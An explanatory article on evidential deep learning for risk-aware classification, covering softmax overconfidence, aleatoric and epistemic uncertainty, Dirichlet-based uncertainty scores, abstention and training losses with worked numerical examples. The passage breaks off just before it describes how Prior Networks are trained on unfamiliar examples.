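# Evidential deep learning and abstention for risk-aware classifiers

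## What a classifier's confidence leaves out

Evidential deep learning (EDL) is a method for training neural-network classifiers. An ordinary classifier takes an input, such as a medical scan, and outputs one probability for each possible label. An evidential classifier instead outputs the parameters of a distribution over those probabilities, using a single pass through one network. The spread of this distribution should show how much the training data supports a prediction. It should be narrow when the data held many similar cases and wide when it held few or none.

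A risk-aware classifier weighs its probabilities, and the uncertainty in them, against the severity of each possible mistake, then returns the most likely label, a safer label or no label. It is meant for settings where one error can outweigh many correct answers. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) cites a fatal crash in 2016 in which a car's vision system mistook a truck for bright sky.

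### How a softmax layer produces probabilities

The last layer of a standard classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which falls as the probability of the correct class $y$ rises.

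The output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits in the example changes nothing, while doubling them raises the top class's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Because the probabilities always sum to one, an input that belongs to none of the classes still has all of its probability divided among wrong labels. The formula does not measure how far the input is from the training data.

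Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues tested LeNet, a small image network, on a handwritten "1" from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, rotating the digit counterclockwise in steps. At slight angles the network labels it 1 with high probability, but it confidently labels it 7 between 70 and 100 degrees and 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018), the earlier paper that introduced EDL, reports 2 instead of 7 in the same experiment, so the particular wrong answer probably depends on the training run. A high probability for 7 here means only that the image resembles a 7 more than the other nine digits.

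Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence can grow with distance from the data. ReLU units pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. If an input $x$ is scaled to $\alpha x$, it stays in one region once $\alpha$ is large enough. Each logit then changes linearly with $\alpha$ at its own rate, so the gap between the highest logit and the rest grows without limit and the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1. The result holds for almost every starting input, under a condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. A rule that rejects only low-confidence inputs therefore cannot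 catch these cases.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on images too. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, gave its top class an average probability of 0.95 on new CIFAR-10 images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. This drop was too small to separate the two groups reliably. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the new CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

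Runaway extrapolation may not be the main cause in practice. According to *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), Pearce and colleagues (2021) observed that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker activations because they lack the features the network learned to detect. They considered overlap more important, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar values in the final layer and the softmax cannot distinguish them.

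Not every modern network is overconfident on familiar data. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image networks of the day were systematically overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest designs at the time were among the best calibrated, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent designs were underconfident on ordinary test images.

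This kind of miscalibration is easy to fix. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016 in one of the three recent networks. The fix did not carry over to unfamiliar conditions. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, and under the heaviest corruptions every recalibration method they tried left one network worse calibrated than it was without recalibration.

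### Chance and ignorance

People can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, however many earlier tosses they have watched. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it by asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half, just as for the coin, but they could remove this uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary (it means "head").

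A classifier can be uncertain because an input is ambiguous or because its training set lacked similar examples. A scrawl halfway between a 0 and a 6 stays ambiguous however many digits the training set contains. A "1" lying on its side is hard for LeNet mainly because the training set had no digits in that position, and adding some would help.

A single probability vector has no room for the difference. Suppose one coin is certainly fair, while a second has an unknown chance $q$ of landing heads, with every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 equally credible. For the fair coin the probability of heads is 1/2. For the unknown coin it is the average over all the possible values,

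$$\int_0^1 q \, dq = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The averaging hides the ignorance. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". Good calibration does not reveal the difference either. Over a long series of such coins with unknown bias, half the first tosses come up heads, so a forecast of 1/2 is as well calibrated for them as it is for fair coins.

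The difference between the two coins can matter when a bettor doesn't have to decide immediately. There is a respectable Bayesian argument that someone who must bet on the next toss now should treat the coins alike, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision is forced. But they point out that one can often refuse, wait or gather information first. A trial toss of the fair coin doesn't help predict the next toss, but one head from the unknown coin raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, so a bettor who can wait for a trial toss of that coin should do so. A hospital that can send a doubtful scan for a second reading is in much the same position.

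The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the problem. Two classes may overlap when a model has one measurement but separate cleanly when it has two. In that case, the uncertainty that looked like chance came from missing information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the terms have a definite meaning only relative to a fixed choice of inputs, labels and candidate models.

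### Distributions over probabilities

A first-order distribution, such as the output of a softmax layer, assigns one probability to each class. A second-order distribution is a distribution over first-order distributions. For the fair coin it is a spike at $q = 1/2$, and for the unknown coin it is flat from 0 to 1.

An ordinary probability, read as a degree of belief, can express ignorance of a single fact, such as the meaning of *kichwa*, well enough. According to *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026), whether a second-order representation is needed depends on what the learner is trying to find out. In supervised learning the target is itself a distribution, the chance of each label given the input, so uncertainty about the target has to range over distributions. Bayesian posteriors over models and ensembles of separately trained networks can both express this uncertainty,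 and *Can we trust our models?* (2026) lists EDL alongside them. EDL's main advantage is efficiency, because the other methods generally need several passes or extra parameters.

For classification, EDL uses the Dirichlet distribution. Its density over probability vectors $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K)$, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one, is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \boldsymbol{\alpha}) = C\, \pi_1^{\alpha_1 - 1} \cdots \pi_K^{\alpha_K - 1}, \qquad C = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(\alpha_1) \cdots \Gamma(\alpha_K)}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K.$$

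The positive numbers $\alpha_k$ are the concentration parameters, $\alpha_0$ is the total concentration, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function (which extends the factorial to non-integers), and $C$ makes the density integrate to one. The mean and variance of each class probability are

$$m_k = \mathbb{E}[\pi_k] = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\pi_k] = \frac{m_k(1 - m_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}.$$

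The proportions among the $\alpha_k$ fix the mean, and for a given mean the total $\alpha_0$ alone fixes the spread.

The Dirichlet parameters behave like counts. If the prior is $\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\beta})$ and we observe $c_k$ cases of each class $k$, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observations, which is proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{c_k}$. This adds $c_k$ to each exponent, so the posterior is $\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\beta} + \mathbf{c})$. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues (2024), a flat prior of [1, 1, 1] and counts of [3, 6, 16] give a posterior of [4, 7, 17], with mean probabilities of 0.14, 0.25 and 0.61. Counts of [7, 7, 7] give [8, 8, 8]. Each class then keeps its mean of 1/3, so the first-order distribution is unchanged, but the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.09. In EDL, the network outputs a pseudo-count for each class,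 called its evidence, and the ratio $K/\alpha_0$, called the vacuity, falls from 1 as the evidence grows. The network learns these pseudo-counts rather than tallying observations, and whether they should be interpreted as counts is a separate question.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, describe the shape such a distribution should have. For an easy, familiar input, it should have a sharp peak near one corner, where a single class has almost all the probability. For a familiar but ambiguous input, the peak should be just as sharp but in the middle. For an unfamiliar input, the distribution should be flat.

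If we set $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ for an ordinary network with logits $z_k$, the mean of the Dirichlet is the softmax output. Adding a constant to every logit then multiplies every $\alpha_k$ by the same factor, which changes their sum $\alpha_0$ but not the mean or the cross-entropy loss. Standard training therefore doesn't favor any particular value of $\alpha_0$, so training a network to indicate when it lacks evidence requires a different loss.

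### Declining to answer

Abstention means returning no label for an input. Deferral means passing the decision to a person, another model or a fallback procedure. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ supplies the label and $g(x)$ is 1 for an answer and 0 for "don't know". With $\ell$ for the loss,

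$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}.$$

If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a network trained on CIFAR-10 got 7.08% of 10,000 test images wrong. When the system abstained on images whose softmax output had entropy above a threshold (entropy measures how evenly the output spreads over the classes), it answered on 84.82% of the images and got 2.05% of those wrong. So softmax scores can separate likely errors from likely successes quite well, at least when the test images come from the same source as the training images, which is the only case Gogulapati tested. The argument for a second-order output therefore has to rest largely on inputs from other sources.

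*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. This distinction only roughly matches the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because ambiguity rejection also covers mistakes by a model too simple for its task.

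### Where the ideas came from

Pattern-recognition systems could decline to answer long before deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces such systems to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. Chow's rule takes the class probabilities as given and rejects an input when the highest one falls below a threshold. A later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), related the error rate to the rejection rate.

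The vocabulary of evidence comes from the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster developed in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in a 1976 book. A belief function can assign belief to a whole set of possibilities without dividing it among the members, so it can represent "It is one of these, and I don't know which." Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from the late 1990s, pairs each opinion of this kind with a Dirichlet distribution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats that pairing as the foundation of EDL.

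Two 2018 papers used the Dirichlet distribution in deep classifiers for this purpose. Malinin and Gales published Prior Networks in February, and Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir published EDL in June. Prior Networks learn to output a flat distribution by training on out-of-distribution examples, which the original form of EDL does not use.

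## How a network's output becomes a Dirichlet distribution

An evidential classifier can keep almost all of an ordinary network. The change comes after the logits. Instead of applying softmax to all $K$ of them together, the classifier passes each logit separately through a function $g$ that never returns a negative number. The result is the evidence for that class, and adding one gives the concentration parameter:

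$$e_k = g(z_k), \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad \alpha_0 = K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k.$$

The added one is the flat prior. If every $e_k$ is zero, only the prior remains, and the Dirichlet is flat.

Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU for $g$ in 2018. In their 2024 paper, they also allow the exponential and softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, and choose between them using validation data. Implementations often clamp the logit before taking the exponential, because the exponential of a very large logit could overflow. A cap of 10 limits the evidence for a class to about 22,000.

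The choice matters more than it might seem. Softmax turned logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same logits give these evidential outputs:

| Activation | Evidence | $\alpha_0$ | Mean probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Softplus | 2.13, 1.31, 0.69 | 7.13 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Exponential | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 14.11 | 0.59, 0.26, 0.14 | 0.21 |

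The predicted class is the one with the most evidence, which also has the highest mean probability. None of the three activation functions reverses the order of the logits, so softmax would have picked the same class, though ReLU can produce ties among negative logits. But the vacuity differs by more than a factor of two. Networks trained with different activations would learn different logits, so the gap between trained models may be smaller, but a vacuity of 0.3 in one is still not equivalent to 0.3 in another.

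Adding 3 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it raises the ReLU evidence from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3 and cuts the vacuity from 0.5 to 0.2. An evidential classifier therefore uses the overall level of the logits to represent the amount of evidence, although whether that level is meaningful depends on the training.

### Belief and vacuity

Subjective logic gives these numbers a second reading. It divides one unit of belief among the $K$ classes and leaves the rest uncommitted:

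$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k = 1.$$

Here $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$ and $u$ is the vacuity. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, the belief in the first class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2. Then $\alpha_0 = 10/0.2 = 50$, so the first class has $0.8 \times 50 = 40$ units of evidence and the Dirichlet is $(41, 1, \dots, 1)$. Adding an equal share of the vacuity to each class's belief gives the mean probabilities, 0.82 for the first class and 0.02 for each of the others.

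Both the total weight of the prior and its equal division among classes are conventions. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write the general form as $\alpha_k = e_k + W a_k$, where the base rate $a_k$ is the prior probability of class $k$ and $W$ is the weight of the prior. The vacuity becomes $W/\alpha_0$. Standard EDL sets $W = K$ and $a_k = 1/K$, so the prior gets heavier as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, the same 40 units of evidence would give a vacuity of 0.96 and a top probability of only 0.04. With $W = 2$, a value that Liu and colleagues trace to work by Jøsang, the vacuity would be 0.05 and the top probability 0.95. Some later versions of EDL tune $W$, and one sets the base rates to the class frequencies in the training data.

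### Scores for the uncertainty

Vacuity depends only on the total concentration. Four other common scores also use the mean probabilities $m_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$. All of them have closed forms, so none requires sampling from the Dirichlet. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, derive the entropy-based ones:

$$\text{entropy of the mean:} \quad H(\mathbf{m}) = -\sum_{k} m_k \log m_k$$

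$$\text{expected entropy:} \quad \mathbb{E}[H(\boldsymbol{\pi})] = \sum_{k} m_k \left( \psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \psi(\alpha_k + 1) \right)$$

$$\text{mutual information:} \quad I = H(\mathbf{m}) - \mathbb{E}[H(\boldsymbol{\pi})]$$

$$\text{total variance:} \quad V = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}[\pi_k] = \frac{\sum_k m_k(1 - m_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of $\log \Gamma$. The difference between its values at two whole numbers is a short sum of fractions. For example, $\psi(4) - \psi(2) = 1/2 + 1/3$.

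The entropy of the mean is meant to track total uncertainty about the label. The expected entropy is meant to track the aleatoric part. It is how unpredictable the label would be if a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet were the true one, averaged over draws. The mutual information is the first quantity minus the second, and it equals how much seeing the label is expected to reveal about the probabilities. Like vacuity and total variance, it is meant to track epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales call it distributional uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about the network's weights. EDL has no separate term for weight uncertainty because it fixes the weights at a single setting.

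The three Dirichlets from the counting example give the following values, with entropies in nats (units based on the natural logarithm):

| $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ | Vacuity | Entropy of the mean | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | 0.167 |
| (8, 8, 8) | 0.125 | 1.099 | 1.058 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| (4, 7, 17) | 0.107 | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.034 | 0.019 |

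The first row represents ignorance and the second represents balanced evidence. Both have mean probabilities of one third, so the entropy of the mean is 1.099 for each, and a system that used only this score would treat the two inputs alike. Every other score separates them, but vacuity alone hardly distinguishes the second row from the third, where one class has a clear lead. Uncertainty due to conflicting evidence, which Gao and colleagues call dissonance, is high in the second row even though vacuity is low.

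The Dirichlet in the first row has no evidence behind it, yet 0.833 of its 1.099 nats, about three quarters, count as aleatoric. This happens because most of the probability vectors in a flat distribution don't put nearly all their probability on one class. But without evidence about an input, a model has no basis for estimating how random its label is, and Ulmer and colleagues report a criticism of the decomposition on these grounds. Expected entropy is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of the label's randomness when vacuity is high.

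When evidence is plentiful, the epistemic scores become partly redundant. Liu and colleagues show that the mutual information approaches $(K-1)/(2\alpha_0)$ as $\alpha_0$ grows, provided the mean converges. For (8, 8, 8), this formula gives 0.042, close to the exact 0.041. Mutual information and vacuity will therefore usually rank well-supported inputs in a similar order, but total variance can rank them differently. The Dirichlet (22, 1, 1) has the same vacuity as (8, 8, 8) and a mutual information of 0.035, but its total variance is only 0.006, less than a quarter as large, because probabilities near 0 or 1 have little room to vary.

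### Pseudo-counts from a density model

The construction so far does not limit the evidence a network can assign to inputs it has never encountered. Hein and colleagues' argument about softmax confidence also applies here. If even one logit of a ReLU network keeps rising with distance from the data, the unclamped evidence grows without limit and the vacuity falls to zero. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, saw a similar effect in a small test. They trained an evidential classifier on records of Titanic passengers, then gave it data about forest fires. Its median vacuity was 0.57 on Titanic test records and 0.003 on the forest-fire data.

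Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, address this by giving each class a fixed budget of evidence. Their model, PostNet, first uses an encoder network to compress an input $x$ into a short vector of features, $\mathbf{z}$. For each class it also learns a probability density over these features with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its density easy to compute. The concentration parameters are then

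$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k \, p(\mathbf{z} \mid k),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples of class $k$. If a class has 5,000 examples and its density at $\mathbf{z}$ is 0.004, it receives 20 units of evidence.

A density must integrate to one, so the evidence for class $k$, integrated over the whole feature space, must equal $N_k$. Training raises the density where the examples lie, which forces it down elsewhere. An ambiguous digit between a 0 and a 6 should fall where both classes have high density, so it receives plenty of evidence for each. An image unlike the training data should fall where every density is near zero, leaving only the flat prior. The model can learn this without out-of-distribution examples. The pseudo-counts are not literal counts of similar images, because the value of a density depends on the scale of the features.

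Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) simplify the design in *Natural Posterior Network*. Their model, NatPN, learns a single density for all classes and multiplies it by a budget to get the total evidence $n$. A separate output gives ordinary class probabilities $p_k$, and $\alpha_k = 1 + n p_k$. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the encoder and the density, an input's evidence almost always tends to zero as the input is scaled up indefinitely, a counterpart to the result of Hein and colleagues.

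This guarantee concerns inputs very far from the data. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Charpentier and colleagues, NatPN scored 94.9 out of 100 at detecting images whose pixel values were outside the normal range, compared with 89.2 for an ensemble. On photographs of house numbers, NatPN scored 77.8 and the ensemble 82.5. The encoder can map an unfamiliar photograph to familiar features, and then the density will be high. For example, they note that a model trained to classify shapes would probably miss a change of color because its features carry no information about color.

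### Dirichlets fitted to many predictions

The parameters can also come from a collection of ordinary softmax outputs. An ensemble of separately trained networks gives several probability vectors for each input, close together where the networks agree and scattered where they do not. Ordinary distillation trains a single network to reproduce the average of these vectors, which loses the scatter. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, instead train one network to output the Dirichlet under which the ensemble's vectors are most likely. For $M$ vectors $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{(1)}, \dots, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{(M)}$, it maximizes

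$$\log \Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_k \log \Gamma(\alpha_k) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1) \log \pi_k^{(m)}$$

averaged over the training inputs. The spread of the Dirichlet now has a concrete target, namely the disagreement within the ensemble.

On CIFAR-10, Malinin and colleagues distilled 100 networks into one. The average error rate was 8.0% for a single ordinary network, 6.2% for the ensemble and 7.3% for the distilled network. But in an artificial problem with three spiral-shaped classes, the distilled network had patches of low epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. These disappeared only when the researchers added a ring of distant points to the training set, along with the ensemble's predictions for them. The method also works less well with very many classes. The remedy in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021),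 as described in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025), is to fit a proxy Dirichlet to the ensemble's outputs and then train the network to match it.

Monte Carlo dropout gets its collection of outputs from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, normally only during training. Leaving it on at prediction time makes each pass slightly different. Hoblos and colleagues run 100 passes and take the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the top class's probability. Rearranging the Dirichlet variance formula then gives

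$$\alpha_0 = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1.$$

For example, a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives $\alpha_0 = 15$. Since this method adds no prior, $\alpha_0$ can be smaller than $K$. For a network trained on MNIST digits, the median of $K/\alpha_0$ was 0.33 on test digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. A ratio above 1 cannot be a share of belief, though it may still be a useful warning.

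The computation these methods need depends mainly on the number of passes. EDL uses a single pass, which takes about as much computation as a softmax classifier's. PostNet adds one density calculation per class, and NatPN adds one in total, both on short feature vectors. An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times the training, storage and prediction work. Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network but still needs several passes per prediction, even if a Dirichlet is fitted to its outputs. Distillation requires training the whole ensemble first but then predicts in one pass, so it suits a system that will make many predictions after training.

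Methods that need less computation do not always perform worse. Ulmer and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on measurements of iris flowers and tested a point far from all three species. The evidential network's Dirichlet was nearly flat, while 50 ensemble members and 50 dropout passes still favored two of the species. But this was only one point in a two-dimensional illustration. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found in *probly* that EDL and PostNet were both worse than a single ordinary network at choosing which images to leave unanswered.

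### What one Dirichlet cannot express

Because $\alpha_0$ alone sets the spread around a given mean, a Dirichlet cannot represent firm knowledge about one question and ignorance about another. Suppose an image clearly shows an animal rather than a truck, but there is no evidence about whether it is a cat or a dog. The distribution over the split between cat and dog is uniform only if both their parameters equal 1. In EDL the truck's parameter is also at least 1, so the mean probability of "animal" is at most 2/3. More evidence for the animals would raise this mean, but would also imply knowledge of the split.

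Gao and colleagues describe a richer kind of opinion that subjective logic has for such cases. Like a belief function, it can assign belief to the set {cat, dog} as a whole. A variant of EDL called the Hyper-Evidential Neural Network uses this kind of opinion.

A second limit is the number of peaks. When every $\alpha_k$ is at least 1, the density is either flat or has a single peak. It cannot represent the belief "this is certainly a 0 or certainly a 6, but I don't know which", which requires probability to concentrate near two separate corners. Malinin and colleagues ran into this limit when distilling their ensembles. The distilled network was consistently more uncertain than the ensemble on unfamiliar images, and they suggest that the ensemble's outputs may have formed several clusters or a crescent. The extra spread did little harm to detecting unfamiliar images, which depends on how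 images rank by uncertainty, but it kept the network from fully matching the ensemble's calibration.

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace the Dirichlet with a mixture of $K$ related ones:

$$p(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \, \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \boldsymbol{\alpha} + \tau \mathbf{e}_k),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_k$ is 1 for class $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The network outputs the weights $p_k$ and the extra concentration $\tau$ along with $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$, still in one pass. With $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = (1,1,1)$, $\tau = 20$ and weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, half of the mixture lies near the first corner and half near the second. Its mean is (0.48, 0.48, 0.04). The single Dirichlet (11, 11, 1) has exactly the same mean and the same total concentration of 23, but it has one peak halfway between the corners, which describes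 a coin toss between the two classes. The total variance is 0.385 for the mixture and 0.023 for the single Dirichlet. Setting $\tau = 1$ and $p_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$ turns the mixture back into an ordinary Dirichlet.

Yoon and Kim trained both versions on clean and ambiguous digits and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Standard EDL's epistemic scores for the ambiguous digits and the clothing overlapped heavily, while the flexible version separated them. The flexible version also changes the loss, the activation and the constraints on the network's weights, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain came from the Dirichlet mixture.

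A credal set is a convex set of first-order distributions that are all considered possible, with no probabilities assigned to them. For a coin of unknown bias, the set can be the whole interval from 0 to 1, whereas a flat Dirichlet implies a 10% chance that the bias is below 0.1. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) applies this idea to EDL by measuring uncertainty over sets of Dirichlet means. Because a credal set has no built-in average, choosing a label requires another rule, such as picking the label with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set.

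## How evidential classifiers are trained, and how training fails

A training label gives the correct class of an example but not the amount of evidence the network should output for it. The loss function has to set that amount indirectly, by penalizing some amounts more than others. The loss that Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018 has one term that fits the Dirichlet to the label and another that penalizes evidence for wrong classes.

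### Fitting the Dirichlet to the label

Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. For a single probability vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the squared error is $\sum_k (y_k - \pi_k)^2$. An evidential network outputs a distribution over such vectors, so the loss averages the error over the Dirichlet:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (y_k - \pi_k)^2\Big] = \sum_k \big( y_k^2 - 2 y_k\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_k] + \mathbb{E}[\pi_k^2] \big).$$

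The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so $\mathbb{E}[\pi_k^2] = m_k^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\pi_k]$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_k (y_k - m_k)^2}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The error term falls as the mean probabilities approach the label, and the variance term falls as the Dirichlet narrows.

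The same averaging works for cross-entropy, where it gives $\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi_y] = \psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y)$, with $\psi$ the digamma function. Averaging the probability before taking the logarithm gives a third loss, $\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_y$. Sensoy and colleagues tried all three and chose squared error, because the other two produced excessively high beliefs and trained less stably. They left the reason to future work. A possible reason is that the losses shrink at different rates. If all the evidence $e$ is for the correct class, the squared-error loss shrinks like $1/e^2$ and the other two like $1/e$. With three classes and 100 units of evidence, the squared-error loss is 0.0009, while the digamma loss is 0.020 and can still fall much further as evidence grows.

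Sensoy and colleagues also proved three propositions about the squared-error loss. The first is that every class's variance term is smaller than its error term. They take this to mean that fitting the label has priority over narrowing the distribution. The second is that the error term falls when the correct class gains evidence and rises when that class loses evidence. The third is that the error term falls when the strongest wrong class loses evidence.

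The third proposition does not extend to wrong classes with less evidence than the strongest wrong class. If $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = (1, 10, 2)$ and the first class is correct, removing the one unit of evidence for the third class raises the error term from 1.47 to 1.54, because the remaining evidence favors the second class even more strongly.

Another limit of these propositions is that they describe changes to the Dirichlet for one example, whereas training changes weights that all examples share. Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that has learned to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. Some 6s also contain a large circle. If the training set has few of these 6s, weakening the response to circles may raise the loss on the 0s more than it lowers the loss on the 6s, so training leaves the misleading evidence in place.

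### Penalizing misleading evidence

The second part of the loss deals with this leftover evidence using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they match.

The calculation starts by setting the correct class's parameter to 1, so that evidence for the correct class goes unpunished. The other parameters keep their values. Call the result $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}$, with total $\tilde{\alpha}_0$. The penalty is its divergence from the flat Dirichlet:

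$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde{\alpha}_0)}{\Gamma(K) \prod_k \Gamma(\tilde{\alpha}_k)} + \sum_k (\tilde{\alpha}_k - 1)\big(\psi(\tilde{\alpha}_k) - \psi(\tilde{\alpha}_0)\big).$$

Any evidence for a wrong class makes this penalty positive. Training adds the penalty to the loss with weight $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$, where $t$ is the current epoch, or pass through the training set. The weight rises from 0.1 in the first epoch to 1 in the tenth and stays there.

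Suppose a network with three classes outputs evidence of 7, 1 and 0, so $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = (8, 2, 1)$ and it predicts class 1. The table gives its loss if class 1 is correct and if class 2 is correct, along with the loss for a network that outputs no evidence.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.116 | 1.207 | 0.667 |
| Variance | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.167 |
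| KL divergence | 0.265 | 1.931 | 0 |
| Total in epoch 1 | 0.178 | 1.435 | 0.833 |
| Total from epoch 10 | 0.417 | 3.173 | 0.833 |

If the network cannot classify this example correctly, outputting no evidence gives the lowest loss, and the KL term makes the reduction in loss much larger. Sensoy and colleagues wanted total evidence to shrink to zero in such cases. The KL term also applies to correct predictions. Here the single unit of evidence for class 2 adds more to the loss than the error and variance terms together.

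Increasing the penalty's weight gradually gives the network time to learn. A network misclassifies many examples in its first epochs, and a full penalty could drive their evidence to zero before the network learns to classify them. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) supports this precaution. On CIFAR-10, EDL reached 88.5% accuracy when the weight rose to 1 over ten epochs, but only 75.0% when it was 1 from the start.

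### Training on unfamiliar examples

The EDL loss uses only ordinary labeled data, whereas Malinin and Gales also give their Prior Networks an explicit target for out-of-distribution examples:

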